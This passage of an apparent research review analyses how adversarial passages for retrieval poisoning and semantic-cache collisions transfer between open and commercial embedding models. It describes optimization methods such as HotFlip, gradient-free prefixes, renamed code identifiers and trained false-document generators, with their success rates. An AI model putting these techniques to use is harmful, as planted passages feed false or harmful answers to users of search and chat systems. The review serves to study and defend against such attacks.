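Transfer between OpenAI's model and the four Qwen models is asymmetric. Prefixes made on OpenAI's model succeed for 80 to 100 per cent of queries on the Qwen models, but prefixes made on the Qwen models succeed for only 10 to 30 per cent on OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues write that prefixes from Qwen3-0.6B reach 10 per cent on OpenAI's model, while their matrix shows 30 per cent for that pair and 10 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Both figures are low, so the conclusion holds either way. They also report that prefixes made on OpenAI's model average 74 per cent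 across targets, but this includes 90 per cent on OpenAI's model itself. Without it, the mean is 71 per cent. These prefixes clearly fail only on Contriever, where they succeed for 20 per cent of queries.

Most of the asymmetry comes from differences between targets. Averaged over the other seven models, sources range from 56 per cent (Contriever) to 71 per cent (OpenAI), while targets range from 20 per cent (OpenAI) to 91 per cent (Qwen3-0.6B). An attacker free to choose any source model would gain less from that choice than from having a Qwen model as the target.

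This complicates the finding about the Qwen family. Prefixes made on one Qwen model do transfer well to the others, as Chang and colleagues say, but so do prefixes made elsewhere. Grouping the off-diagonal cells gives these means:

| | Qwen targets | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes made on Qwen models | 91% | 36% |
| Prefixes made on other models | 81% | 39% |

A family effect would show up as the ten-point difference within the first column. The effect is absent for Qwen3-0.6B, where Qwen sources average 90 per cent and other sources 93. It is clearest for Alibaba's commercial model, where Qwen sources average 93 per cent and other sources 73. Prefixes from the smallest open Qwen model succeeded on that service for every query, so an attacker who guessed the family correctly would not have needed access to the service.

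Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attack requires some knowledge of the target's architecture, or a good guess at it. The published version of their paper lists weak transfer between different architectures as a limitation. The matrix supports this for OpenAI's model and Contriever as targets, but not as a general rule, since prefixes made on Contriever, a descendant of BERT, reach the top five for 90 per cent of queries on two of the Qwen models.

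### How much one matrix can show

The matrix shows that a short text optimized without access to a commercial model can rank highly on it, and that this happens much more often on some services than on others. The individual cells are less reliable. The paper's experiments use 100 queries per dataset, but every cell is a multiple of ten, which would be very unlikely with 100 queries. The transfer test may have used only ten queries, or the figures may be heavily rounded. If it used ten, a cell of 30 per cent means three successes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent, and would not differ reliably from a cell of 10 per cent. The row averages are steadier, though the cells in a row probably share the same queries and so are not independent tests.

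The matrix also lacks controls. Chang and colleagues compared their prefixes with the bare message and with a pasted copy of the query on GTE, their default model, but the matrix has no column for either. This makes it hard to tell why prefixes made on all the other models work on the Qwen models. The Qwen models may share weak points with many encoders, or the message may need only a few words about finance to outrank the fifth-best legitimate document on those models. Testing a prefix made for a different financial question would have helped distinguish these explanations.

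FiQA is easier to attack than some other corpora. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, the direct attack on GTE typically needed around 15 tokens to pass 80 per cent, so a ten-token prefix would be less effective there even against GTE itself. Nobody has published the same matrix for a second corpus.

### Other evidence on related models

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested passages made with GASLITE on all nine of their open encoders. Transfer was generally limited, but it occurred between related models: Contriever and Contriever-ms, the two MPNet encoders, and E5 and Arctic, which was trained on top of E5. Transfer was weaker when the passages targeted a wide range of queries.

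Zhong and colleagues found less than 0.5 per cent for the first of those pairs with many-query passages. The two findings are compatible, because a fine-tuned encoder may keep enough of its parent's behaviour for a text to be close to one particular query but not to hundreds of queries at once.

Aiming a passage at one query does not guarantee transfer, however. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) built meaningless 256-character strings by trying up to 50,000 single-character changes and keeping those that raised the cosine similarity with the query. Like the prefix method, this needs only the model's output. When each model was attacked directly on FiQA, the strings outscored the best relevant passage for 92 per cent of queries on E5, 81 per cent on BGE-base and 91 per cent on Contriever.

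The strings Gupta transferred between these three encoders had limited success on FiQA and three of the other four datasets. The exception was NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents, where strings made for one model sometimes scored higher on another model than the best relevant passage. Even there, they could reach only the first few hundred results, far from the top five.

Two studies that attacked single queries on FiQA without gradients reached quite different conclusions about transfer. Gupta rejected any string that contained a query word of three letters or more, whereas Chang and colleagues allowed any token in their prefixes, and "business" was the most common one on FiQA. The targets also differed. Gupta's transfer test includes no Qwen model, and the only encoder common to both studies is Contriever (in different versions), one of the two hardest targets in the matrix.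 The published results don't show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

### Moving the prefix within the text

An attacker who knows which encoder a system uses may still not control how the system splits or rearranges documents. Chang and colleagues therefore optimized prefixes for the start of a message and then inserted them at later positions, using the same model for optimization and testing. On most models, the message still ranked in the top five for more than half of the queries, wherever the prefix was placed.

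OpenAI's model was the exception. Success fell from 80 per cent with the prefix at the start to almost nothing with it at position 20. They suggest that OpenAI's model encodes word position more explicitly than the others do, but this is a conjecture, because they could not inspect the model and ran no test that rules out other explanations. For instance, the drop could come from the prefix's new neighbours, since it was optimized to stand directly before the message. The drop at later positions gives no real protection, because success on OpenAI's model was 60 per cent when they optimized the tokens for the end of the text.

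They also scattered the ten tokens at random through the message and averaged over ten arrangements:

| Model | Recall@5 with scattered tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 91% |
| GTE | 90% |
| Voyage | 88% |
| Qwen-v4 | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68% |
| Contriever | 22% |
| OpenAI | 6% |

Chang and colleagues single out OpenAI's result, but scattering the tokens also cuts the success rate against Contriever by nearly four-fifths, from 100 per cent. These two models are the hardest targets in the transfer matrix, which might mean that models sensitive to the arrangement of tokens are harder to reach with another model's prefix. Eight models are too few to settle the question, and scattering also cuts success against Qwen3-0.6B, the easiest target, by about a third.

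Prefixes made on OpenAI's model are the most fragile on that model when their position is changed, but the most successful on other models. Whatever makes position matter to OpenAI's encoder seems to have little effect on most of the others.

A third test kept the prefix and changed the message. The prefix raised the cosine similarity between query and text for every message tried, from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. Chang and colleagues report similarities, not ranks, so the test does not show how often the new texts would have reached the top five.

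### Code search

The largest experiment on transfer to a commercial embedding model concerns program code. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took code snippets unrelated to a query and renamed their functions and variables to move each snippet's vector towards the query's. The renaming doesn't change what the code does. They chose the new names using gradients from a source model, with an added reward for names whose tokens resemble the query's.

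The source models were CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) and OASIS (1.5 billion). The targets included Nomic-embed-code, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and Voyage-code-3, Voyage AI's commercial code model. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of a query and an unrelated snippet from each of two datasets, CosQA (Python) and CLARC (C++). They measured the increase in cosine similarity caused by the renaming, multiplied by 100.

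Raw gains are hard to compare between models because each has its own scale. They also report the average gap between a query's similarity to its correct snippet and to an irrelevant one. Dividing the gain by that gap shows how far the renaming moved a snippet towards the score of a correct answer. The snippets in this table all come from CodeT5+:

| Target | CosQA: gain | CosQA: gap | CosQA: share of gap closed | CLARC: gain | CLARC: gap | CLARC: share of gap closed |
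|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (the source) | 38.9 | 33.6 | 116% | 26.6 | 27.1 | 98% |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 39.8 | 99% | 24.7 | 48.3 | 51% |
| OASIS | 18.2 | 21.4 | 85% | 13.1 | 31.2 | 42% |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 33.6 | 81% | 14.0 | 33.9 | 41% |

On CosQA, the average snippet's score gets most of the way to a correct answer's on every target model. On CLARC, it gets about halfway or less on the three models other than the source. Snippets made on OASIS raised similarity on Voyage-code-3 less, by 19.0 on CosQA and 8.8 on CLARC.

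The gains also depend little on the wording of the query. For paraphrases not used in the optimization, the gain on Voyage-code-3 from CodeT5+ snippets was 25.2 on CosQA, compared with 27.1 for the original queries.

The effect on rankings follows the same pattern. For each query, Wang and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the irrelevant snippets with adversarial versions made for that query. On CosQA, the share of queries with the correct snippet ranked first fell from 79.4 to 4.4 per cent for Voyage-code-3 and from 73.8 to 3.0 per cent for Nomic-embed-code. On CLARC, it fell from 81.0 to 48.5 per cent for Voyage-code-3 and from 80.0 to 45.6 per cent for Nomic-embed-code.

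That set-up favours the attacker, because around 50 snippets in a pool of 500 compete for the same query. With five attacked snippets per query on CosQA, Voyage-code-3's first-place rate still fell by 58.8 points, but the correct snippet dropped out of the top five for only an additional 19.4 per cent of queries.

A more realistic test used 20 queries and one shared pool of 500 snippets, with one adversarial snippet for each query. Mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, scaled to 100) fell from 79.0 to 40.8 on CodeT5+ but only from 81.2 to 66.8 on Nomic-embed-code, where the correct snippet stayed in the top five as often as before. The results for this test cover the three open models but not Voyage-code-3.

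These transfer results have no reliable upper bound for comparison, because Wang and colleagues could not run their own attack directly on Voyage-code-3, which gives no gradients. They ran an older method, CodeAttack, through the service. It raised the similarity by 5.2 points using 10.8 million requests, while snippets transferred from CodeT5+ raised it by 28.0 points. But CodeAttack was designed for classifiers, so the comparison mainly shows that it is a weak attack in this setting.

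On CosQA, snippets made on CodeT5+ gained more when tested on OASIS (18.2) than snippets made on OASIS itself (13.7). This suggests that much of the gain does not come from weaknesses specific to one model.

An ablation supports this. Without gradients, the method mostly substitutes words from the query, yet it still gained 35.4 points on Nomic-embed-code, compared with 39.3 for the full method. When Wang and colleagues kept the gradients but dropped the reward for query-like names, the gain on that model fell to 22.7. They do not determine what causes the transfer, but mention overlapping training data as one possibility.

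The target models also have limited variety, since OASIS and Voyage-code-3 use the same tokenizer and Nomic-embed-code's differs in a single entry. Snippets made with CodeT5+ transfer even though its vocabulary is about a fifth the size, so the attack does not depend on a shared vocabulary. Transfer does seem easier to predict between models that share one. On CosQA, the correlation between a snippet's gain on the source and its gain on Voyage-code-3 is 0.88 when the source is OASIS and 0.64 when it is CodeT5+.

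### Cohere, and further tests on OpenAI's model

The evidence for Cohere comes from *VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2026). They trained small language models to write fluent but false documents, with a reward for outranking the best legitimate document on an open encoder, SimLM-base. For each query, the generator was given the query and the top-ranked document, and wrote one replacement. They compared this method with HotFlip and with prompting Qwen3-8B, without this training, to write such a document. The table gives the share of queries for which the adversarial document ranked first, averaged over eight datasets. The SimLM-base averages are approximate because they are recalculated from two published group means.

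| Method | SimLM-base (the source) | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 6–7% | 1% |
| Prompting alone | 50% | 66% |
| Trained generators (three versions) | 76–81% | 84–89% |

HotFlip's 1 per cent on Cohere's model is weak evidence against transfer, since the method rarely reached first place even on its source model. The result for prompting is more informative, because those documents were written without an encoder and still came first for two-thirds of queries on Cohere's model. Training against SimLM-base added roughly 20 points. Most of the success of Huang and colleagues on Cohere therefore comes from text that any good retriever would rank highly, and only the remainder can come from transferred optimization. The results on FiQA are similar, with 65 per cent for prompting and 91 to 97 per cent for the trained generators.

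Two further studies concern OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and neither isolates the effect of transfer between models. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a case study on 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor. Attack documents prepared with the open encoder MiniLM for general security corpora were never retrieved. Documents optimized with the target's own model ranked first or second in all three scenarios tested. For the failed documents, both the encoder and the corpus were new, and the corpus was full of product names and configuration syntax. The study attributes the failure to both changes.

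*TROPT* (2026) reports only direct attacks, which provide a ceiling for transfer on a harder task. It optimized ten passages directly on the target model using 61 queries about Harry Potter, then tested them on 62 other queries against the MS MARCO corpus. Success was between 72 and 76 per cent on both E5 and OpenAI's model. The attack on OpenAI's model did not use gradients.

None of these tests include Google's embedding models. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but as a language model that reads a set of functions and picks the one described. When they replaced two irrelevant functions with adversarial ones, its accuracy on Python fell from 95 to 79 per cent. This result doesn't show how Google's embedding service would perform, because that service would compare vectors without reading the candidates side by side. From the other providers, the tests cover only one general-purpose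 model from OpenAI, one English model from Cohere, and two models from Voyage AI, a small general one and one for code.

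## Why a passage works on one encoder and fails on another

Most papers on retrieval attacks offer a likely cause for their transfer results in only a sentence or two. No published retrieval study appears to have changed one property of an encoder, held the others fixed and measured the effect on transfer. The literature suggests six causes, which can operate together: different vocabularies, dependence on one model's gradients and token vectors, unusually long passage vectors, different architectures, different training data, and the number of queries a passage must serve. Only the last has been tested by direct comparison. Evidence for the others comes from neighbouring fields or from pairs of encoders that happen to differ in few respects.

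### Different vocabularies

An encoder with a different vocabulary splits a passage into tokens other than the ones the optimizer scored. Li and colleagues (2026) made passages on DIVER, and the samples they print run English, Chinese, Turkish and German fragments together. An encoder with a mostly English vocabulary has to break such a string into single characters or replace parts of it with a catch-all token for unknown text.

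The best evidence that tokenization affects transfer comes from text classifiers. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) attacked 63 models that sort film reviews by sentiment or news stories by subject, replacing words with synonyms until the classifier got the text wrong. For each source model, they took 500 texts that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled each of the other models.

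The researchers changed one property at a time between the source and target models. Some models are easier to fool than others, so they trained each target twice from different random starting weights and used transfer between the two copies as a base rate. The table shows the average gap to this base rate, in percentage points, when source and target differ in a single property. The two attacks are a greedy search and a genetic algorithm.

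| Property that differs | News, greedy | News, genetic | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (characters, word fragments or whole words) | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture (type of network) | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Source of the word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Size (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenization mattered most in all four columns, although the gaps are small under the genetic attack. The ranking may also hold for retrievers, but the size of the effect will probably differ. A model that reads characters and one that reads whole words differ far more than two encoders with different lists of word fragments. Replacing words with synonyms also leaves the text readable, whereas HotFlip mostly produces gibberish.

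In retrieval, a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee transfer, and passages can transfer without one. Contriever and Contriever-ms split every text into the same tokens, yet many-query passages hardly transfer between them. The code snippets that Wang and colleagues made on CodeT5+ did transfer to models with much larger vocabularies.

### Dependence on one model's scores

Li and colleagues speculated in 2025 that HotFlip passages fail on other encoders because the method relies heavily on the source model's gradients, and because different encoders assign different vectors to the same token. They did not test either idea.

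The prefixes of Chang and colleagues and the strings of Gupta come from searches that never compute a gradient, yet they also often fail on a second encoder, so gradients can't be the whole explanation. Like HotFlip, these searches keep a change when it raises the score on one model. With the settings Li and colleagues used, HotFlip compares up to 500,000 candidate texts for a single passage (5,000 steps with 100 replacements each), all on the source model. Some of the changes it keeps bring the text closer to the subject of the queries, and those would probably also raise the score on another encoder. Others exploit peculiarities of the source model's weights. Both kinds raise the source model's score, so the search keeps both, and a longer search has more chances to find peculiarities.

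A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose encoders A and B score a passage for a question about loans by averaging fixed scores for its tokens, and that a passage consists of two different tokens. These scores are invented:

| Token | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| loan | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| interest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| rare token X | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| rare token Y | 0.9 | 0.0 |

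There are ten possible passages. These three matter:

| Passage | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| X Y (best for A) | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| loan the (ordinary text) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| loan interest (best for A and B together) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An attacker who sees only A picks the two rare tokens, and the resulting passage ranks far above the ordinary passage on A but below it on B. An attacker who maximizes the average over both encoders picks "loan interest", which scores 0.40 lower on A than the rare tokens but works on both encoders. An attacker who sees only B also picks "loan interest", which transfers to A without loss. The attack therefore transfers from B to A but not from A to B, an asymmetry that also appears in real transfer matrices.

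The example illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. The conclusion is built into the invented scores, which differ between the encoders only for the rare tokens. Real encoders also don't add up fixed token scores, because a token's effect depends on its neighbours.

*Confundo* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real systems. Its attack trains a language model to write poisoned texts. Training against one embedding model raised the attack's success mainly on systems that use that model, while training against three also raised it on other retrievers. These success rates measure whole question-answering systems, including the language model that reads the search results, so they do not isolate the effect on retrieval.

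### Long vectors

The dot product depends on vector length as well as direction, so a passage with a long embedding can score highly without pointing closely towards the query. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared the embedding lengths of ordinary passages with those of adversarial passages they had optimized without queries, for two encoders on ArguAna.

| Encoder | Mean length, ordinary passages | Mean length, adversarial passages | Ratio |
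|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.0 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.1 |

On Contriever, an average adversarial passage needs a cosine of only 0.16 with the query to score as high as an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.80. On Dragon+, it needs 0.74. This fits the direct attacks, which succeeded easily on Contriever and had little effect on Dragon+. Li and colleagues describe the link between vector length and robustness as an intuition they plan to explore. They measured lengths only on the model under attack, not on a second encoder.

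Vector length might still limit transfer. A passage that succeeded on Contriever because its vector was long would lose that advantage on a target that scores by cosine, which does not depend on length. Dot-product scores do depend on length, but the target computes its own vector for the passage, which need not be long. The switch from dot product to cosine cannot explain the near-zero transfer rates in the 2025 matrix, because all seven encoders in it use the dot product. A target's vulnerability to long vectors also does not help an attacker who optimizes on other encoders. In the 2026 study, passages made on seven other encoders failed on Contriever, even though long vectors make it easy to attack directly.

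### Shared architecture and shared training data

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) gives the most direct architectural explanation. Its adversarial documents, optimized on a surrogate retriever, reached the top ten for an average of 64.7 per cent of queries across five retrievers. The rate was highest on DPR, at 72.8 per cent, which the paper attributes to DPR's architectural similarity to Contriever. It was 61.4 per cent on ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token instead of using one vector for each. DPR and ColBERTv2 also differ in training, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

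The 2025 matrix also includes Contriever and DPR, and hardly any HotFlip passages transferred between them. Both studies use the same two architectures, so something else must account for most of the difference between 72.8 per cent and almost nothing, most likely the kind of text. *RefineRAG* (2026) and *Led to Mislead* (2026) also find that readable adversarial text transfers to other retrievers, and both attribute this to meaning.

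ReasonEmbed and Qwen3-Embedding are another pair in the 2026 matrix with a common design, as both build on the Qwen3 language model. Direct attacks on HotpotQA work to some extent on both, but passages made for one hardly ever succeed on the other. Architecture did matter for the classifiers that Yuan and colleagues tested, though partly because some targets resist all transferred attacks better than others do. On the news data with the greedy attack, 44.8 per cent of the texts that fooled one LSTM (an older type of network) also fooled another LSTM, but only 19.0 per cent fooled BERT-type models. Of the texts that fooled a BERT-type model, 35.7 per cent also fooled an LSTM. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect.

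There is even less evidence on training data. Wang and colleagues proposed overlapping training data as one possible reason their code snippets transferred, but did not test it. Several encoders in the 2025 matrix were trained on MS MARCO, yet transfer between them is negligible. In the classifier study, all models for a given task were trained on the same examples, but fewer than half of the texts that fooled one LSTM fooled another. This suggests that models trained on the same data can still have different weaknesses. Training data may still matter, but no study compares retrievers with the same design and varying amounts of shared data.

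### The number of queries

The direct evidence comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif, who used one optimizer and the same nine encoders throughout their comparison and found that transfer weakened when passages targeted a wide range of queries.

One possible reason is that a many-query passage is retrieved by smaller margins. Its vector has to lie between many query vectors, so it cannot be very close to any of them. Suppose a passage must score above 0.80 to be retrieved. On the source model, a single-query passage scores 0.95 for its query, and a many-query passage scores 0.82 for each query that retrieves it. If each score drops by 0.10 on another encoder and the threshold stays the same, the single-query passage is still retrieved with 0.85, but the many-query passage drops to 0.72 and is no longer retrieved for any of its queries.

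These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the margins for real passages. But the explanation can be tested by checking where transferred many-query passages rank on the target model. If small margins are the cause, these passages should often rank just outside the top results, for example at position 50 or 200. If they depend entirely on peculiarities of the source model, their ranks should be close to that of a random string. The published top-20 rates are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

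### Similar encoders and two tests on semantic caches

Two 2026 studies test transfer outside document search, on semantic caches. To avoid answering similar questions repeatedly, a chat service can store each prompt's vector with the language model's answer in a semantic cache. When a new prompt's vector is close enough to a stored one, the service returns the stored answer. An attacker can plant a prompt that produces a harmful answer and has a vector close to that of an innocent question. If a user then asks the innocent question and gets the harmful answer, the two prompts have collided.

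In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a suffix to malicious prompts. They optimized the suffix using gradients from one embedding model, with a penalty for unnatural text, and then tested the prompts on caches that used other models. The four encoders were MiniLM and small versions of GTE, E5 and BGE. The table gives the percentage of innocent questions that hit the planted prompt.

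| Encoder in the cache | Suffix made on MiniLM | Suffix made on GTE | Suffix made on E5 | Suffix made on BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
| GTE | 78.6 | 92.1 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| E5 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 52.6 | 81.7 | 93.1 |

The encoders fall into two pairs, MiniLM with GTE and E5 with BGE. Transfer averages 82 per cent within the pairs and 55 per cent between them. No encoder is an especially good source or easy target. Each target's average over the other three sources is between 61 and 67 per cent. In the matrix of Chang and colleagues, by contrast, differences between targets accounted for most of the variation.

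Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures and training objectives. Their results are the clearest evidence for this explanation, but their table includes no measure of similarity other than transfer itself, and they do not show what MiniLM shares with GTE but not with E5. Calling two models similar because attacks transfer between them does not explain why the attacks transfer.

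The version of the attack that optimizes on a surrogate also reached hit rates of 78.2 per cent on AWS's caching service and 86.7 per cent on Microsoft Azure's. These are not direct-transfer rates, because this version checks each promising candidate once on the real service and resumes the search if it fails.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the similarity explanation less well. The paper tests 200 attack prompts, with prefixes optimized on BGE-large, unchanged on four other encoders. Each prompt contains the victim's question word for word and asks for a normal answer followed by a false statement. The similarity cutoff for each encoder is set so that 500 pairs of ordinary paraphrased questions all count as matches.

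| Encoder in the cache | Cutoff (cosine) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (the source) | 0.800 | 100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6B) | 0.556 | 65.0% |
| GTE-small | 0.904 | 59.5% |
| E5-small | 0.888 | 38.5% |
| MiniLM | 0.617 | 23.0% |

Qwen3-Embedding has the highest transfer rate, although it derives from a large language model and has a different vocabulary. If shared architecture drove transfer, the three smaller BERT-type encoders should have higher rates. Qwen3-Embedding's lead over GTE-small is only 11 prompts out of 200 and could be chance, but its lead over the other two is too large to explain that way.

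The two studies also report different results for E5, although both used the same small version. Attacks made on BGE-small collided on it 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.5 per cent for attacks made on BGE-large. For GTE-small the two rates are close, at 56.1 and 59.5 per cent. The cause is unclear because the studies used different prompts, cutoffs and BGE models. But any explanation of transfer to E5 based on similarity to BGE would have to apply to one BGE model and not the other.

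The attack prompt repeats the victim's question, so the two will have somewhat similar embeddings on any encoder. On BGE-large, 17.5 per cent of the successful prompts collided without an optimized prefix. Liang and colleagues don't report this control for the other encoders, which makes the Qwen3 result harder to interpret. Qwen3-Embedding has a low cutoff, so the question alone may have been enough to make many of the prompts collide. The commercial matrix raises the same doubt, since prefixes from nearly every source did well on the Qwen models there.

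A collision is also usually easier to achieve than a top-20 rank, because the cache compares one similarity with a fixed cutoff, while a retriever ranks the passage against the whole corpus. An adversarial text with a cosine of 0.81 to a question passes a cutoff of 0.80 whatever else the cache holds. In a corpus of millions of passages, 20 legitimate ones with higher cosines would keep it out of the top 20. In a small corpus with little on the subject, the rank could be the easier test. Both cache attacks also target one known question, whereas the passages in the 2025 matrix had to serve many queries. The attacks' success rates are therefore compatible with the near-zero rates in that matrix, even though its encoders are mostly close relatives. Similarity between encoders may well help an attack transfer, but the 2025 result shows that it is not enough.

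### Agreement on ordinary text

The failures are puzzling because different encoders seem to represent ordinary text similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and data increasingly represent the world in the same way, and that larger models and more varied training drive this. For text embeddings, this idea is called universal geometry, as in the title of *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). *mini-vec2vec* (2025) explains that, if the idea is right, the similarity between "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" should depend little on which model computes it.

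If encoders A and B agreed exactly on every text, adversarial passages would transfer almost perfectly, and a passage that scored 0.95 on A would score about 0.95 on B. Since most don't transfer, the agreement must be only approximate, or limited to the kinds of text people write.

The similarity between encoders is probably only approximate. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that vision and language models agree across whole datasets about how items relate to each other, but that this agreement weakens substantially when the comparison requires matching distances. Retrieval depends on such fine differences. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on MS MARCO, for example, attacks tended to fail when the competing documents were slightly stronger. Liang and colleagues found that the same 500 pairs of paraphrases required a cutoff of 0.556 on Qwen3-Embedding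 and 0.904 on GTE-small. The cosine of an ordinary sentence pair therefore depends heavily on the model, and two encoders can rank texts in the same order while giving them different scores.

Researchers disagree about how similar different models' representations are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that results vary with the similarity measure and that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets that paper's argument as implying that some of the measured agreement may come from chance correlations.

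Privacy research offers some practical evidence that different encoders represent text in similar ways. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct texts from their vectors without access to the encoder that produced them. Using 8,000 leaked pairs of a text and its vector, they trained a linear map on top of a public encoder to imitate the hidden one, then used the imitation to train their reconstruction model. For vectors from an OpenAI model on question-and-answer text, the average similarity between reconstruction and original rose from 0.28 to 0.48. Some of the gain may come from the extra training text that the imitation made usable, but the result still suggests that a linear map learned from ordinary text captures part of what a commercial encoder represents.

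However, agreement between encoders on ordinary text is weak evidence that they will agree on optimized text. An optimizer looks for texts that score exceptionally high on the source model, so it tends to find inputs on which that model is unusual, even if they are rare. In the toy example, the encoders agree exactly on three of the five tokens, and the attacker who sees only A picks the other two. This explanation is still a proposal. Researchers could test it by using the usual measures of agreement to check whether encoders agree less on adversarial passages than on ordinary passages about the same subjects.

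### Concentrated embedding spaces

Li and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that make an encoder easy to poison. One is how tightly its vectors cluster, which they measured by averaging the cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of vectors from each corpus. A high average means that the vectors point in similar directions.

On MS MARCO, encoders with more concentrated vectors (a higher average cosine) were easier to poison, with a correlation of r = 0.91 (p < 0.01) between average cosine and poisoning success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that a concentrated space may be more vulnerable to attacks that depend on exact term matches.

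The correlation is less reliable than it looks. It rests on only seven encoders, because the paper excludes Contriever, whose long vectors would distort the result. With so few points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99. Four of the seven encoders have attack success rates below 1 per cent on MS MARCO with 50 passages, so BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed determine most of the result. The paper calculates 36 correlations between two measures of geometry and six measures of robustness across three datasets, and reports a significant link between concentration and poisoning only on MS MARCO.

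More importantly for transfer, the figure concerns white-box attacks, in which the attacker optimizes on the target itself. It indicates which encoders are easy to attack directly, but not which are vulnerable to passages optimized on other encoders, because every transfer rate in the study was below 1 per cent, leaving almost no variation to explain. The finding that larger Qwen3 embedding models are generally harder to poison has the same limitation. On HotpotQA, the direct attack reached 25.1 per cent of queries on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0 per cent on the 8-billion one.

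Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty on similar document vectors, which cut the average cosine on FiQA from 0.801 to 0.139 and left retrieval quality unchanged. The model did not become consistently more robust to misspellings, synonyms and other changes in query wording. They did not report poisoning or transfer tests on it, so the link between concentration and poisoning remains a correlation.

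### An experiment that would separate the causes

The design that Yuan and colleagues used for classifiers would also suit retrievers. It requires a set of small encoders trained from scratch, each of which differs from a reference encoder in one respect:

| Encoder | Difference from the reference encoder |
|---|---|
| Same recipe | random starting weights only |
| New vocabulary | a token list of the same size, built from other text |
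| New architecture | for example, each token attends only to earlier tokens |
| New training data | question–passage pairs with no overlap |
| New score | cosine in place of dot product |

For every pair, the experimenters would use the same strong optimizer to make three versions of the passages: one for a single query, one for a single concept and one for a broad set of queries. They would attack the target directly to measure the highest success achievable, and include plain text and a pasted copy of the query as controls. They would also record each passage's rank and vector length on the target, since success rates alone don't show near misses. They would save the passages at intervals during optimization. If success on the target rises and then falls while success on the source keeps growing, the optimizer has begun to fit peculiarities of the source.

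The encoder trained with the same recipe provides the base rate and is the most informative of the five. If many-query passages fail on it, differences in vocabulary, architecture and training data aren't needed to explain the failure, which would come from the particular weights each training run produces. If those passages transfer well to it but fail on the encoder with the new vocabulary, tokenization is a real barrier.

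Contriever and Contriever-ms come closest to this experiment among published models. The additional training on MS MARCO reduced transfer between them to almost nothing. This suggests that differences in the particular weights cause the failure, at least for many-query passages, but the two models also differ in training data.

Modifying a finished encoder would take less compute than training new ones, but it may not give a clean comparison. Li and colleagues converted the smallest Qwen3 model so that each token attends to the whole text, then fine-tuned it on MS MARCO. They saw no consistent change in robustness to query variations, and could not tell whether attending to the whole text made no difference or the conversion needed far more training.

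## Query words and readable text as a source of transfer

Encoders differ in vocabulary, weights and training data, but developers train them all to score a passage highly when it is relevant to the query. An adversarial passage should therefore transfer if it relies on features that all retrievers score highly, such as the query's own words or text on the query's subject, rather than on peculiarities of the source model.

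If this idea is right, a text that merely keeps the query's words should transfer better than the output of a strong optimizer, even to rankers of a very different design. Transfer should also shrink when the attacker cannot use those words. Consistent with this, Gupta's strings contained no query word of three letters or more and had little success on a second encoder.

### Optimized passages and a damaged copy

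The most telling evidence comes from a control that its own researchers dismissed. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, attacked retrievers without knowing any queries. They took an existing document and looked for a nonsensical text with nearly the same vectors, so that the nonsense would appear wherever the document did. Unlike HotFlip, the search changes vectors and not words. One network, trained on MS MARCO, turns a document's token vectors back into text and gets about 99 per cent of the tokens right. A second, much smaller network, trained afresh for each document, shifts the vectors so as to

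minimize: (squared distance from the original vectors) − min(difference in wording, λ)

The first term keeps the new text similar to the original, as measured by the encoder, and the second makes its wording differ from the original's. The constant λ, usually 5, caps the reward for different wording, and a higher λ leaves the two texts with fewer words in common.

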